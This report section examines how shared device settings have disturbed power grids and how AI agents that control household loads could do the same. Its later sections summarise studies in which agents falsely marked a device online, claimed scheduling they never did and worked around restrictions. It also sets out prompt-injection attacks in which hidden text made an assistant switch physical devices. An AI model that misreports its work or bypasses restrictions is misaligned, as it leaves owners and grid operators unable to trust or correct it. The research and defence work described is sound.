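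*Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), compares the power at risk to the capacity of 9 to 13 large power stations. Reserves across the continental European grid could cover a loss of up to 3 gigawatts. If each station supplied about a gigawatt, the inverters could have removed three to four times as much power as the reserves could replace, turning a small surplus into a large shortage.

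The frequency would not have had to rise very far to reach the old limit. In January 2019, when frozen readings misled a German controller, the frequency fell by 0.192 Hz. A rise of the same size would have brought it within 0.01 Hz of the limit.

The government ordered a retrofit in July 2012 through an ordinance, the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung*. Transmission operators published a list of the affected inverters and the permitted fix for each, and local network companies had to carry out the work, according to the operators' page *System Stability Regulation*. Grid operators paid for the retrofit. Inverters do not all stop at once if each reduces its output gradually as the frequency rises, or if different inverters stop at different frequencies. For example, if 10 gigawatts of inverters had shutdown limits spread evenly over 1 Hz, each 0.1 Hz rise would remove 1 gigawatt instead of all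 10.

Other countries had such settings too, and ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) included a retrofit strategy for small generators across continental Europe. BMWi also describes a related problem at 49.5 Hz. Generators that disconnect at that frequency are more dangerous in one respect, because the grid is already short of power when they stop.

Engineers found the 50.2 Hz problem before it could cause a blackout. They added up the capacity of devices with the same limit, so the effect on the grid was calculated but not observed. The case is good evidence that a dangerous setting can spread across many devices over years while every device follows the rules.

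### Small generators in Britain

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire. Protective equipment cleared the fault in under 0.1 seconds, and the line was back to normal about 20 seconds later. The grid's operator at the time, National Grid ESO (2020), considered this normal for a lightning strike. But several generators then reduced their output or stopped:

| Source of the loss | Generation lost (MW) |
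|---|---|
| Small local generators, immediately after the strike | About 150 |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 |
| Little Barford gas power station, steam turbine | 244 |
| More small local generators, as the frequency fell | About 350 |
| The rest of Little Barford | 397 |

The losses totalled almost 1,900 megawatts, while the operator held 1,000 megawatts of automatic reserves. In little over a minute, the frequency fell to the level at which load shedding begins, and relays disconnected 931 megawatts of demand, according to TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*. More than a million customers lost power. *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator Ofgem, adds that over 500 rail services were disrupted. It attributes the disruption of rail and other services to the providers' own safety systems and problems with their backup power.

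The small generators had loss-of-mains protection, which switches a generator off if its part of the network becomes isolated from the rest of the grid. This protection detects isolation from indirect signs. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* explains that short circuits elsewhere can trigger one type, vector shift protection. Another type responds to a rapid change in frequency, which the loss of a large power station can also cause. On 9 August, the loss of the first 1,131 megawatts made the frequency fall fast enough to disconnect about 350 megawatts more, according to National Grid ESO's technical report.

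This was a small cascade, in which one loss of generation caused another until load shedding stopped the fall in frequency. Utility Week notes that the losses at Hornsea and Little Barford together exceeded the operator's reserves, so the power cut would probably have happened even if the small generators had stayed connected. Local network companies had little detailed monitoring of small generation, so the amount lost is uncertain. Estimates for the later group range from 350 to 430 megawatts.

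Engineers knew about the weakness before the power cut. The repair programme told owners to remove vector shift protection and to disconnect only if the frequency changed by 1 Hz per second for at least half a second (Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme*). A 50 Hz grid with 150 GW·s of stored energy would have to lose 6 gigawatts at once to reach that rate, according to the formula for the rate of change.

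Owners had until 31 August 2022 to comply, after which they could ultimately lose their grid connection. In the first funding round, 2,000 generators with a combined capacity of 4,352 megawatts received £6 million, an average of £3,000 each, according to NESO, the current grid operator. But after the fourth round, National Grid ESO reported that too few sites with the most sensitive frequency settings had applied, and these were the sites that mattered most.

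### Data centres in Virginia

The clearest cases involving loads come from northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Their computers can't tolerate even a brief loss of voltage, so the buildings have uninterruptible power supplies, which switch the computers to batteries or a flywheel within a fraction of a second. If the problem lasts, diesel generators take over. A data centre that moves to its own power has the same effect on the grid as a load switching off.

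At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line, causing a permanent fault. Automatic equipment, which restores service after temporary faults, tried three times from each end to reconnect the line. As a result, the grid had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes in its *Incident Review* how about 1,500 megawatts of load, all of it from data centres, dropped off the grid. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of it. Many data centres count voltage disturbances and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute. In this incident, the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and roughly 1,260 megawatts left the grid at that moment. That load stayed off the grid for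 hours because staff had to reconnect the sites by hand.

The counting scheme and the automatic attempts to restore the line were each reasonable, but nobody had designed them to work together. The effect on the grid was mild. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off equipment that was supporting it.

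NERC advised grid companies to model such loads, study how many might disconnect at the same time, and agree on how quickly they could reconnect. The advice was not binding, and the events continued. PJM recorded another loss of about 1,500 megawatts of load on 17 February 2025. Utility Dive reports that NERC puts a loss that month at 1,800 megawatts.

### A larger event in 2026

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to their own power. The sudden loss of load raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid as well. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 megawatts, making this the largest such event in its history. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. That drop is slightly smaller than the two groups combined, perhaps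 because other demand changed at the same time.

*Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors recorded voltage disturbances along the eastern United States and as far west as Chicago. Operators quickly reduced generation and brought the balance back within its required limits in nine minutes. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. One group of loads disconnected and caused another to disconnect, but the chain went no further. The 2024 review had not described a chain of this kind.

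Engineers disagree about what was wrong with the data centres' settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, says the sites are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centres' power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry copied designs from site to site without coordinating them with one another or with the grid, and that no individual setting was wrong.

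The 2024 event supports Savalia's explanation, because most of the lost load disconnected when a standard sequence of attempts to restore a line triggered schemes that count disturbances. PJM's preliminary account of the 2026 event mentions only one line fault before the first group disconnected, which fits Bernabeu's explanation better. The two explanations are compatible, because an overly sensitive setting has a larger effect when it is copied to many sites.

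On 16 July, six days before the event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write binding standards for computing loads. Without waiting for those standards, PJM proposed in November 2026 to require computing loads of 50 megawatts or more to stay connected through routine disturbances of voltage and frequency. New sites would have to comply from 16 January 2027, and existing ones would generally have a year. PJM says the July event would have had smaller effects if the data centres had followed these requirements. It serves about 10 gigawatts of such loads and expects up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030.

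A rule may not prevent every event of this kind. Cryptocurrency-mining sites have also disconnected during voltage dips. In a presentation of NERC's lessons from these disconnections, PJM (2026) warned that improvements were unlikely to help with faults on more than one of a line's three phases.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, leaving more than 50 million people without power. In some regions of Spain, power took as long as 16 hours to return. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years. The final report, which 49 experts published in March 2026, found many interacting causes, with voltage control central among them.

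Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Spanish rules had renewable power plants absorb it in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A hypothetical solar farm that absorbs 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 12 after its output dropped to 60 megawatts. The voltage would rise, and the farm would not absorb more reactive power to bring it back down.

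From 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage began to rise at many points on the grid. Small wind and solar plants cut another 208 megawatts. Demand on local networks appeared to increase by 317 megawatts, partly because high voltage was switching off rooftop solar panels, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected and took 355 megawatts of generation with it. Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and another 928 megawatts across several provinces disconnected almost immediately after that. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generation disconnected.

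The plants' voltage limits were close together, though not identical, and close to normal operating levels. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, while the standard European maximum was 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so the required margin was at most 5 kilovolts. Some had lower limits than the rules permitted, and some disconnected without the short delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

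Manual control added to the problem. Grid operators had equipment that could absorb more reactive power, but only about 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Staff had disconnected some of it earlier that day, when the voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect it.

Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it is meant to correct a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers also reduces the flow on transmission lines, which tends to raise voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects the claims that too much renewable energy or too little inertia caused the blackout. The way renewable plants controlled voltage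 did matter, and Spain could have required them to control it differently.

The panel recommended this, along with automatic switching of the equipment that absorbs reactive power, a maximum voltage of 420 kilovolts, and checks of generators' protective settings. Its recommendations, which are voluntary, also include keeping small solar installations connected through short periods of high voltage.

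### Thermostats, chargers and kettles

Devices can also act together when nothing on the grid has failed. Lee and Zhang of Cornell University studied smart thermostats in 2022 and found that shared default schedules can raise the morning peak in electric heating. The thermostats let homes cool overnight and then reheat them before people wake up, which makes many heaters work hard at once.

Car chargers could do something similar at the start of a cheap night rate. Suppose 100,000 cars each need two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If their owners plug them in at a steady rate over eight hours and charging begins immediately, about 25,000 cars charge at once for most of that time, using 175 megawatts. If all the cars start charging at midnight instead, they immediately use 700 megawatts. Batteries that respond to the same balancing price can also change their power at the same time, which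 may then change that price, as in the price loops described earlier.

People also cause surges in demand without any software, as British television audiences do when they put the kettle on at the same time, but operators plan for those surges. A peak that returns every night is at least as easy to forecast, so an unannounced change to the schedule may be more dangerous than the schedule itself. If a supplier moved its cheap rate, or a manufacturer changed a default in a software update, the peak could come at an hour the operator did not expect. For now, these schedules are better evidence that devices can raise peaks and crowd local networks than that they can cause sudden disturbances.

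### What the cases imply for AI-controlled fleets

The official cases differ in the equipment involved and in how far the trouble went:

| Case | Loads or generators? | Shared cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 50.2 Hz | Generators | The same frequency limit | Risk found in time |
| Britain, 2019 | Generators | Sensitive loss-of-mains protection, along with two large failures | Disturbance with a short cascade, then load shedding |
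| Virginia, 2024 | Loads | Similar schemes for counting voltage dips | Mild disturbance |
| Virginia, 2026 | Loads | Similar responses to abnormal voltage | Disturbance with a second wave of disconnections |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Generators | Fixed reactive power and narrow voltage margins | Full cascade and blackout |

Together they show that one shared cause can change many devices at once without an attacker, even if the devices have different owners and no common control room. This answers the first question of the three-part test. An AI agent managing a fleet of batteries would have the same problem however good its decisions were, because each battery's inverter has its own protective settings.

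It's much harder to draw conclusions about the agent's decisions from these cases. The devices in Virginia measured the voltage and switched when it crossed a limit. The voltage change reached all of them through the grid at nearly the same instant, with no internet connection involved. An agent that sends commands through an aggregator's servers would usually act more slowly, which would give the grid's fast reserves time to respond. Only inertia can counter a change that takes less than a second, as Lakshminarayana and colleagues point out.

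Whether loads switch on or off also matters. In Virginia the loads disconnected from the grid, whereas many of the simulated attacks switched loads on. None of the official cases shows a fleet of household devices accidentally starting together and causing a disturbance.

The Iberian blackout comes closest to showing how decisions can contribute to a grid disturbance. Before the collapse, some plants reduced output in response to market schedules and prices, which was an ordinary commercial choice. These choices did harm because the grid had so little voltage margin and because the plants' reactive power followed their output. An AI agent trading for a large fleet could contribute to a disturbance in the same way, by making a reasonable choice when the grid could not tolerate it.

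People chose the 50.2 Hz limit long before enough inverters used it for it to matter. The German case is therefore a closer precedent than it first appears for an AI agent that configures devices or writes their schedules, instead of switching them moment by moment. The agent's settings would stay in place after the conditions that justified them had changed.

Bad settings might be easier to correct in such a fleet. Germany and Britain had to arrange for old equipment to be corrected site by site, over years, and Britain paid owners to take part. An aggregator that can update its devices remotely could correct a bad setting much sooner, if someone noticed it. But it could also spread a bad setting just as quickly, whereas the German inverters accumulated over years, which gave engineers time to find the problem.

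## Where do AI agents already control loads, and how reliably?

Aggregators' software already decides when many household devices run, and companies describe some of this software as AI. Language models have a smaller role so far. They control household devices mostly in experiments, and they mostly advise engineers in grid control rooms.

A system that only advises leaves the decision to a person. One that schedules sets when a device will run, and one that acts switches the device or changes its setpoint immediately. Only scheduling and acting require actuator access.

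### Aggregators' platforms

Kraken, a London energy software company, said in March 2025 that it could control more than 270,000 household devices with over 1.7 gigawatts of load (*Building the largest EV VPP in the world*, 2025). By July it had connected more than 500,000 devices with 2 gigawatts (*Residential VPP hits 2GW*, 2025). In December it reported 2.5 gigawatts of household capacity and another 3.2 gigawatts from large batteries and power generation (*No coal for Christmas!*, 2025). Kraken's commercial product automatically schedules charging and heating for times when demand is low and power is cheaper.

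The March figures average 6.3 kilowatts per device, close to the full power of a home car charger. The total therefore probably assumes that every device is running at full power, although at any moment many cars are fully charged or on the road. By July the average had fallen to about 4 kilowatts, perhaps because the count included smaller devices such as thermostats.

The American aggregator Renew Home's platform covers 8 million devices, most of them smart thermostats, according to Latitude Media's *An alternative vision of residential flexibility for data centers*. The thermostats make small automatic changes to heating and cooling, which Renew Home's *Partner profile* attributes to a mix of smart devices, energy data and AI. The company changed its name to Everyday Electric in October 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant*).

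In June 2026 Renew Home, Sunrun and Tesla offered 16.8 gigawatts of flexible capacity, with slightly more than 9 gigawatts from thermostats and the rest from batteries (ESS News' *Sunrun, Tesla, Renew Home announce plans for 16.8 GW virtual power plant* (2026)). That is more than 22 times California's record battery dispatch. But this capacity is for sale, and the companies say they could deploy it within months of signing a deal. According to St. John's *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home team up on massive 16GW virtual power plant*, it would be many virtual power plants near clusters of data centres, so a single command would not necessarily reach all of it.

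When such a platform is labelled "AI", a learned model might choose the charging times, or it might only forecast demand while a conventional program chooses them. Only the first arrangement fits this report's definition of an AI agent.

Fleet size doesn't measure reliability either. The steady output in California's 2025 battery test is better evidence, but the test covered the batteries, communications and dispatch software together, so it can't show how well any learned model performed.

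### Language models in charge of a house

Home Assistant is free software for controlling household devices from different manufacturers in one place. It runs in millions of homes, though probably only a fraction of them let a language model control anything. An owner can already let an AI agent control these devices with an add-on that gives a language model more than 90 tools for monitoring and operating them.

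In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested how well smart home agents cope with a power outage. They connected nine language models to a working Home Assistant system with simulated devices and gave the agents four hours' warning of the outage, one hour's warning or none.

Each run had three stages:

1. **Before the outage**, an agent with a warning could charge the household's electric car, whose battery would later power the home.
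2. **During the outage**, it had to keep critical devices running without draining the car below 30%, the reserve needed for an evacuation.
3. **After the outage**, it had to return every device to its earlier state, critical devices first. Some devices came back switched off, reset, unreachable or with the wrong setting, and every run included at least one such fault.

The researchers gave each model two versions of its instructions. The first was short and told the agent to restore the home as a grid operator restores a network. The second was a longer rewrite, produced by an automatic method that used 30 other simulated homes for practice. The researchers tested every combination of nine models, three warning periods, two sets of instructions and 15 random starting conditions, 810 runs in all.

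The table gives each model's averages across the three warning periods, in per cent. The first number in each cell is for the short instructions and the second is for the optimised ones.

| Model | Faults repaired | Critical demand met | Car battery left |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 96 → 94 | 93 → 77 | 15 → 20 |
| qwen3.8-27b | 94 → 94 | 84 → 62 | 20 → 28 |
| gemma-4-31b | 82 → 85 | 96 → 88 | 8 → 18 |
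| gpt-5-mini | 81 → 89 | 96 → 85 | 16 → 20 |
| gemma-4-26b-a4b | 76 → 72 | 93 → 94 | 9 → 14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56 → 29 | 95 → 87 | 7 → 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37 → 4 | 92 → 94 | 7 → 7 |
| mistral-small-3.2-24b | 30 → 23 | 93 → 91 | 7 → 8 |
| gpt-5-nano | 20 → 13 | 93 → 89 | 6 → 8 |

With the short instructions, the two best agents repaired about 95% of faults and the weakest repaired 20%. The agents differed much less in how much critical demand they met.

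The optimised instructions made six of the nine agents save more of the car's battery but meet less critical demand. The change was largest for qwen3.8-27b, whose share of critical demand met without warning fell from 75% to 47%. A family that may have to evacuate might accept this trade-off, but one that depends on a medical device probably would not. Nobody had asked the simulated household which it preferred. Even the highest average battery level, 28%, was below the evacuation reserve.

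### How the agents failed

One agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, switched off a refrigerator that was marked critical because it held food. Another, running on gpt-5-mini, could not reach a television's smart plug after the outage. The agent sent a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online", and later relied on that status as proof that the plug was working.

A false status is worse than an unrepaired plug, because other software may rely on that status. The agent created this one itself, unlike the frozen readings in Germany in 2019. An aggregator that used such records to count its available devices would promise the grid more flexibility than it could deliver.

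Many agents identified the problem but did not act on it. One based on gpt-oss-120b recommended charging the car before the outage, then reported that it had no tool for doing so, although it had one. An agent using gpt-5-nano received a disaster alert and drafted a software bug report. After the power had returned, an agent using deepseek-v4.1-flash with the optimised instructions applied a rule against charging the car during an outage. Some agents also relied on their own earlier notes over the devices' recorded history.

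The test used only one home, which the researchers built by hand with simulated devices. No grid was attached, so the experiment can't show whether the agents' mistakes would disturb one. The test also gave priority to critical devices, which included high-power equipment such as car chargers and water heaters. That order may suit one house, but the local network could struggle to recover if a whole street restored its heaviest loads first.

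Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so the results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 could do. Small models were still worth testing because an agent that depends on a remote data centre may be unreachable during an outage. One of the small models, qwen3.8-27b, needs only about 14 gigabytes of memory and can run at home on battery power.

### Scheduling appliances by price

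In an earlier study of a more routine job, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (July 2026) had five language models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger, using real half-hourly electricity prices from Britain. A user made a request in ordinary language, and the model looked up the prices and set the start times. The researchers compared the schedules with the cheapest possible ones, which a conventional optimisation program had calculated. All of the more than 1,100 runs used archived data, and none involved physical appliances.

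The models did very well on ordinary tasks when they issued commands in a structured format. Four of the five scheduled every appliance, and the fifth, Llama-3.3, succeeded in 97% of runs. The median cost of each model's schedules was within 0.01% of the optimum. In rare cases the cost was much higher, and one Qwen-3 schedule cost 123% more than the optimum.

All five models became less reliable when software had to extract their commands from free text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then succeeded in only half of its runs. In most of its failures with a single appliance, it issued no command but told the user that the appliance was scheduled.

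This helps to explain an earlier result. According to Jonah and colleagues, El Makroum and colleagues found that two open models could schedule one appliance perfectly but could not coordinate three. One of those models, Qwen-3, coordinated all three in the new study when it used structured commands. The earlier system also gave each appliance its own agent, so the command format may not fully explain the difference.

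The models did worse when a cheap schedule conflicted with a firm limit. In one scenario the household could draw at most 9 kilowatts. The car charger used 7.4 kilowatts, the washing machine 2 and the dishwasher 1.8, so the charger could not run at the same time as either of the others. GPT-4o-mini broke this limit every time, even though it had found the cheapest schedule in every ordinary run with structured commands. Across all the conflict scenarios, compliance ranged from 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 50% for Llama-3.3.

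Two models invented schedules for impossible requests. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly explained that an appliance had to finish by 06:30, then started it half an hour too late. A person who read only the explanation would have missed the mistake. The researchers therefore recommend having separate software check every schedule before it reaches a device.

Clearer instructions did not reliably help in either experiment. When Jonah and colleagues told the models to put firm limits before cost, some improved, but Llama-3.3 went from correctly reporting half of the impossible requests to reporting none.

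The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, because one study measured repairs after an outage and the other measured planning for the next day. But both studies suggest that success on an easy task poorly predicts how an agent will behave when its goals conflict. An aggregator that chose a model by average cost savings could have picked GPT-4o-mini, which ignored the power limit.

A language model may also not need to choose the times. Over a simulated week, electricity cost £24.63 to £25.00 with the three agents tested and £24.62 with a conventional program that used only prices. Such programs solved each day's schedule in under a second. The language model's advantage was that it could understand requests in plain English. It could pass these to a conventional program for scheduling, as some systems already do.

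Language-model agents have also controlled real equipment. In a study cited by Jonah and colleagues, agents ran the heating and cooling in occupied offices and improved energy use and comfort. This is evidence that agents can control individual buildings, but not that they can control an aggregator's fleet.

### Assistants for control rooms

California's grid operator began a trial of language models in 2025. The models help manage requests to take equipment out of service for planned maintenance, according to Mainzer (2025), in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. They do not switch anything. The supplier, OATI, told GovTech that it knew of no earlier case of AI supporting real grid operations. Its developers adapted the system to the operator's past outages and procedures after months of listening sessions with more than 200 of the operator's staff (Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI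 outage management pilot*).

Other systems are demonstrations or research projects. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, has a public demonstration of aLLarMa, which answers questions about grid alarms (EPRI, 2026). Its Raphson tool runs engineering studies for planners. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (NLR, 2025), from a US national laboratory, describes eGridGPT as a tool to support operators' decisions. In *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025), language-model agents call conventional software to calculate power flows and test the N-1 rule on standard model grids. The agents gave correct answers with every language model tested.

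| System | What it does | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OATI's Genie | Helps to manage maintenance requests | Office work | Trial |
| aLLarMa | Explains alarms and suggests basic actions | Advises | Public demonstration |
| Raphson | Runs planning and protection studies | Advises | Research and development |
| eGridGPT | Interprets data and simulations | Advises | Research project |
| ChatGrid | Displays grid data and answers questions | Advises | Research prototype |
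| GridMind | Runs grid calculations | Advises, using test grids | Research prototype |
| X-GridAgent | Plans and runs analyses | Advises, using a synthetic Texas grid | Research prototype |
| PowerChain | Runs analyses of local networks | Advises | Research prototype |
| GAIA | Handles dispatch tasks | Disputed | Research prototype |
| PowerAgent | Carries out grid workflows | Acts, according to Rafy | Research prototype |
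| Grid-Agent | Corrects breaches of grid limits | Acts, according to Rafy | Research prototype |
| Mylonas and colleagues' assistant | Runs analyses on a model of the Greek grid | Advises, and acts only with approval | Research prototype |

Researchers use the word "action" loosely. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists GAIA, PowerAgent, Grid-Agent and GridMind as systems that execute actions. But Jin and Kim present GridMind as decision support, and its agents run calculations on model grids. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) classifies GAIA as a system that doesn't operate software tools at all. So the label "action-executing" is weak evidence that an agent can open a breaker on a working grid.

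Mylonas and colleagues' own assistant used a detailed computer model of the Greek transmission grid. In 590 runs it chose the right tool 96.5% of the time and completed 93.7% of its tasks, so about one run in 16 failed. An operator who reviews each answer might tolerate that failure rate, but it would be far too high for an agent that switched equipment unsupervised. The assistant needs an operator's approval before any action with effects beyond the analysis.

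Advice from an AI agent can still affect equipment. EPRI's plans for Raphson include an agent that uses simulation software to check and update the settings of protective relays. If an engineer installed a wrong setting from the agent, it could go unnoticed until a fault occurred, much as the German inverters' frequency limit caused no trouble for years.

AI tools in grid control rooms may gain more authority. The US Department of Energy is funding AI to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). But Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), a preview of a national workshop on AI in the electricity system, still treats AI that changes grid operations as a future possibility.

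Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that utilities mainly use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and a lack of records limit wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Without such records, investigators would struggle to tell whether a harmful command came from false data, a bad instruction or the agent's mistake.

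## How do AI agents with actuator access differ from SCADA-controlled loads?

An investigator has less to reconstruct when a utility switches a load through SCADA than when an AI agent does it. A remote switch on a water heater can only turn it off or on, and the command log shows which it did. An AI agent might have read a price, a storm warning and an email from the owner before turning off the same heater, and any of them could have affected its choice.

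An AI agent can send its commands through a SCADA system, so both can control the same load. This section therefore compares commands that a learned model chooses with commands from a fixed program or a control-room operator.

| | Load under SCADA | Load under an AI agent | Evidence for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible commands | A short list that engineers set in advance | Any sequence of the agent's tools, including new automations | Observed in a test home |
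| Inputs | Readings and commands in fixed formats | The same, plus text such as emails, alerts and web pages | Measured, including how often such text misleads models |
| Same input, same action? | Yes for a fixed program, not always for a person | Not always | Measured in other tasks, inferred for fleets |
| Reports of device state | From sensors, which can fail or freeze | From sensors, and then through the agent's own account | Observed in simulated homes |
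| Speed | Seconds to minutes, because a person usually decides | Usually seconds or more for a language model | Inferred from the speed of models and of grids |
| Override | Control-room staff, or crews at the site | The owner, aggregator or manufacturer, depending on the product | Mostly inferred |

### Commands, reports and overrides

An engineer can test both positions of a switch, but not every sequence of actions an AI agent could take. The agents in the household outage experiment had more than 90 tools, which allow more than 729,000 different three-step sequences, before counting the settings for each step. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also found that some agents wrote automations for future outages when they should have been dealing with the current one. Automations are standing rules, such as one that starts a heater at a certain hour, and they keep running after the agent has finished.

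Fixed programs give the same output whenever they receive the same input. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, so two identical requests can lead to different actions. A request may also go to a different model. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a developer's report on how it tested a model), safety filters pass some requests to an older model, which happened in 23% of the runs on one benchmark. The filters look for content related to hacking and biology, so an ordinary heating schedule would probably not trigger them often. But the older model could still make some decisions for an aggregator that had tested only the newer one.

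Human operators aren't perfectly consistent either, so the contrast is with fixed programs more than with SCADA as a whole.

Sensors can mislead both kinds of controller, as the frozen readings in Germany did. An agent can also introduce errors of its own, because people may rely on its summary instead of the readings. Besides the agent that faked a plug's status, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez describe one that ignored a four-hour outage warning and reported that nothing was wrong. An aggregator's agent with a similar fault might report a dispatch as complete without mentioning the batteries that never responded. Newer models may report more reliably, since Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models.

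If a SCADA system overrides an agent by rejecting its command, the agent may be able to look for another route, which a fixed program cannot do. In monitoring its own internal use, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions to achieve a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of responses. To illustrate the scale, if the same rate applied to agents making a decision every half hour in 10,000 homes, up to 48 of their 480,000 daily decisions would involve a workaround. Most of these might be harmless, and the original figure comes from very different work, but a rate that seems negligible for one user can matter across a fleet.

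### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an agent mistakes text in its input for an instruction and follows it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to how agents handle input. Ordinary programs have separate channels for different kinds of input. A SCADA system that receives 49.9 in its frequency field can only treat the value as a number. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results from its tools as one continuous text. Markers separate the parts, but the model can still treat a sentence from a web page as if the user had written it.

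A prompt injection is direct if someone types the instruction into the conversation, and indirect if the agent finds it in outside material. An attacker can use either kind to request any action the agent's tools allow. False data injection is more limited, because a fixed controller that receives a false price can respond only in the ways its designer allowed.

An agent that ignored all outside text would be safe from indirect injection, but it could not respond to a storm warning or a notice from the grid operator. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective in standard tests because they suppress outside text. They tested eight defences on tasks where the agent had to act on what it read, and none protected the agent reliably while keeping it useful and fast. Some that checked the agent's actions raised its running cost up to threefold, and others refused so readily that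 the agent could not complete complex tasks.

### A home assistant that operated the wrong devices

The clearest evidence that prompt injection can affect physical devices comes from tests of assistants running on Google's Gemini models. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in ordinary messages and shared documents. When the user later asked about that material, the assistant read the instructions and could follow them. In demonstrations the researchers presented in August 2025, an assistant opened windows, turned off lights and switched on a boiler. They ran every test on their own accounts.

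The study covered 14 attack scenarios, which included theft of emails and unwanted video recording as well as device control. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical on a scale that measured harm to the user. Opening a window counted as severe because a burglar might climb in, while switching on a boiler counted as moderate. A grid operator would rank the boiler higher, because a window motor draws very little power.

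Google learned of the findings in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. It then added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and software that scans for injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues judged that such defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14 working. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, expected the problem to "be with us for a while".

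Google had already barred Gemini from some actions on locks, gates and garage doors, and warned users not to rely on its home controls for anything safety-critical, according to a notice quoted by the software developer Willison (2024). Gemini could still operate lights, power and climate control. Restrictions like these protect a house from intruders but still let the assistant control its larger loads.

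On the first question of the three-part test, the demonstration shows that injected text can give an outsider indirect actuator access in one home. It does not show that an outsider can control devices in many homes at once, and a single boiler has no noticeable effect on a grid.

### How well models resist in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to mislead 13 leading models. About 3.2% of their 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

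Newer models are better at resisting attacks of this kind. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, made a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models. According to Anthropic's system card, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of misleading Fable 5.1 on the first attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

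Indirect attacks remain harder to resist than direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resistance to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect, so failures were nearly 300 times as common in the indirect test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but more often on attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

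Anthropic warns that tests with a fixed set of attacks can create a false sense of security, because a real attacker can try something new. So it also tested against attackers that adapt. The table shows how often attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, with and without extra software that inspects what the model reads.

| Test | Without the extra software | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% |
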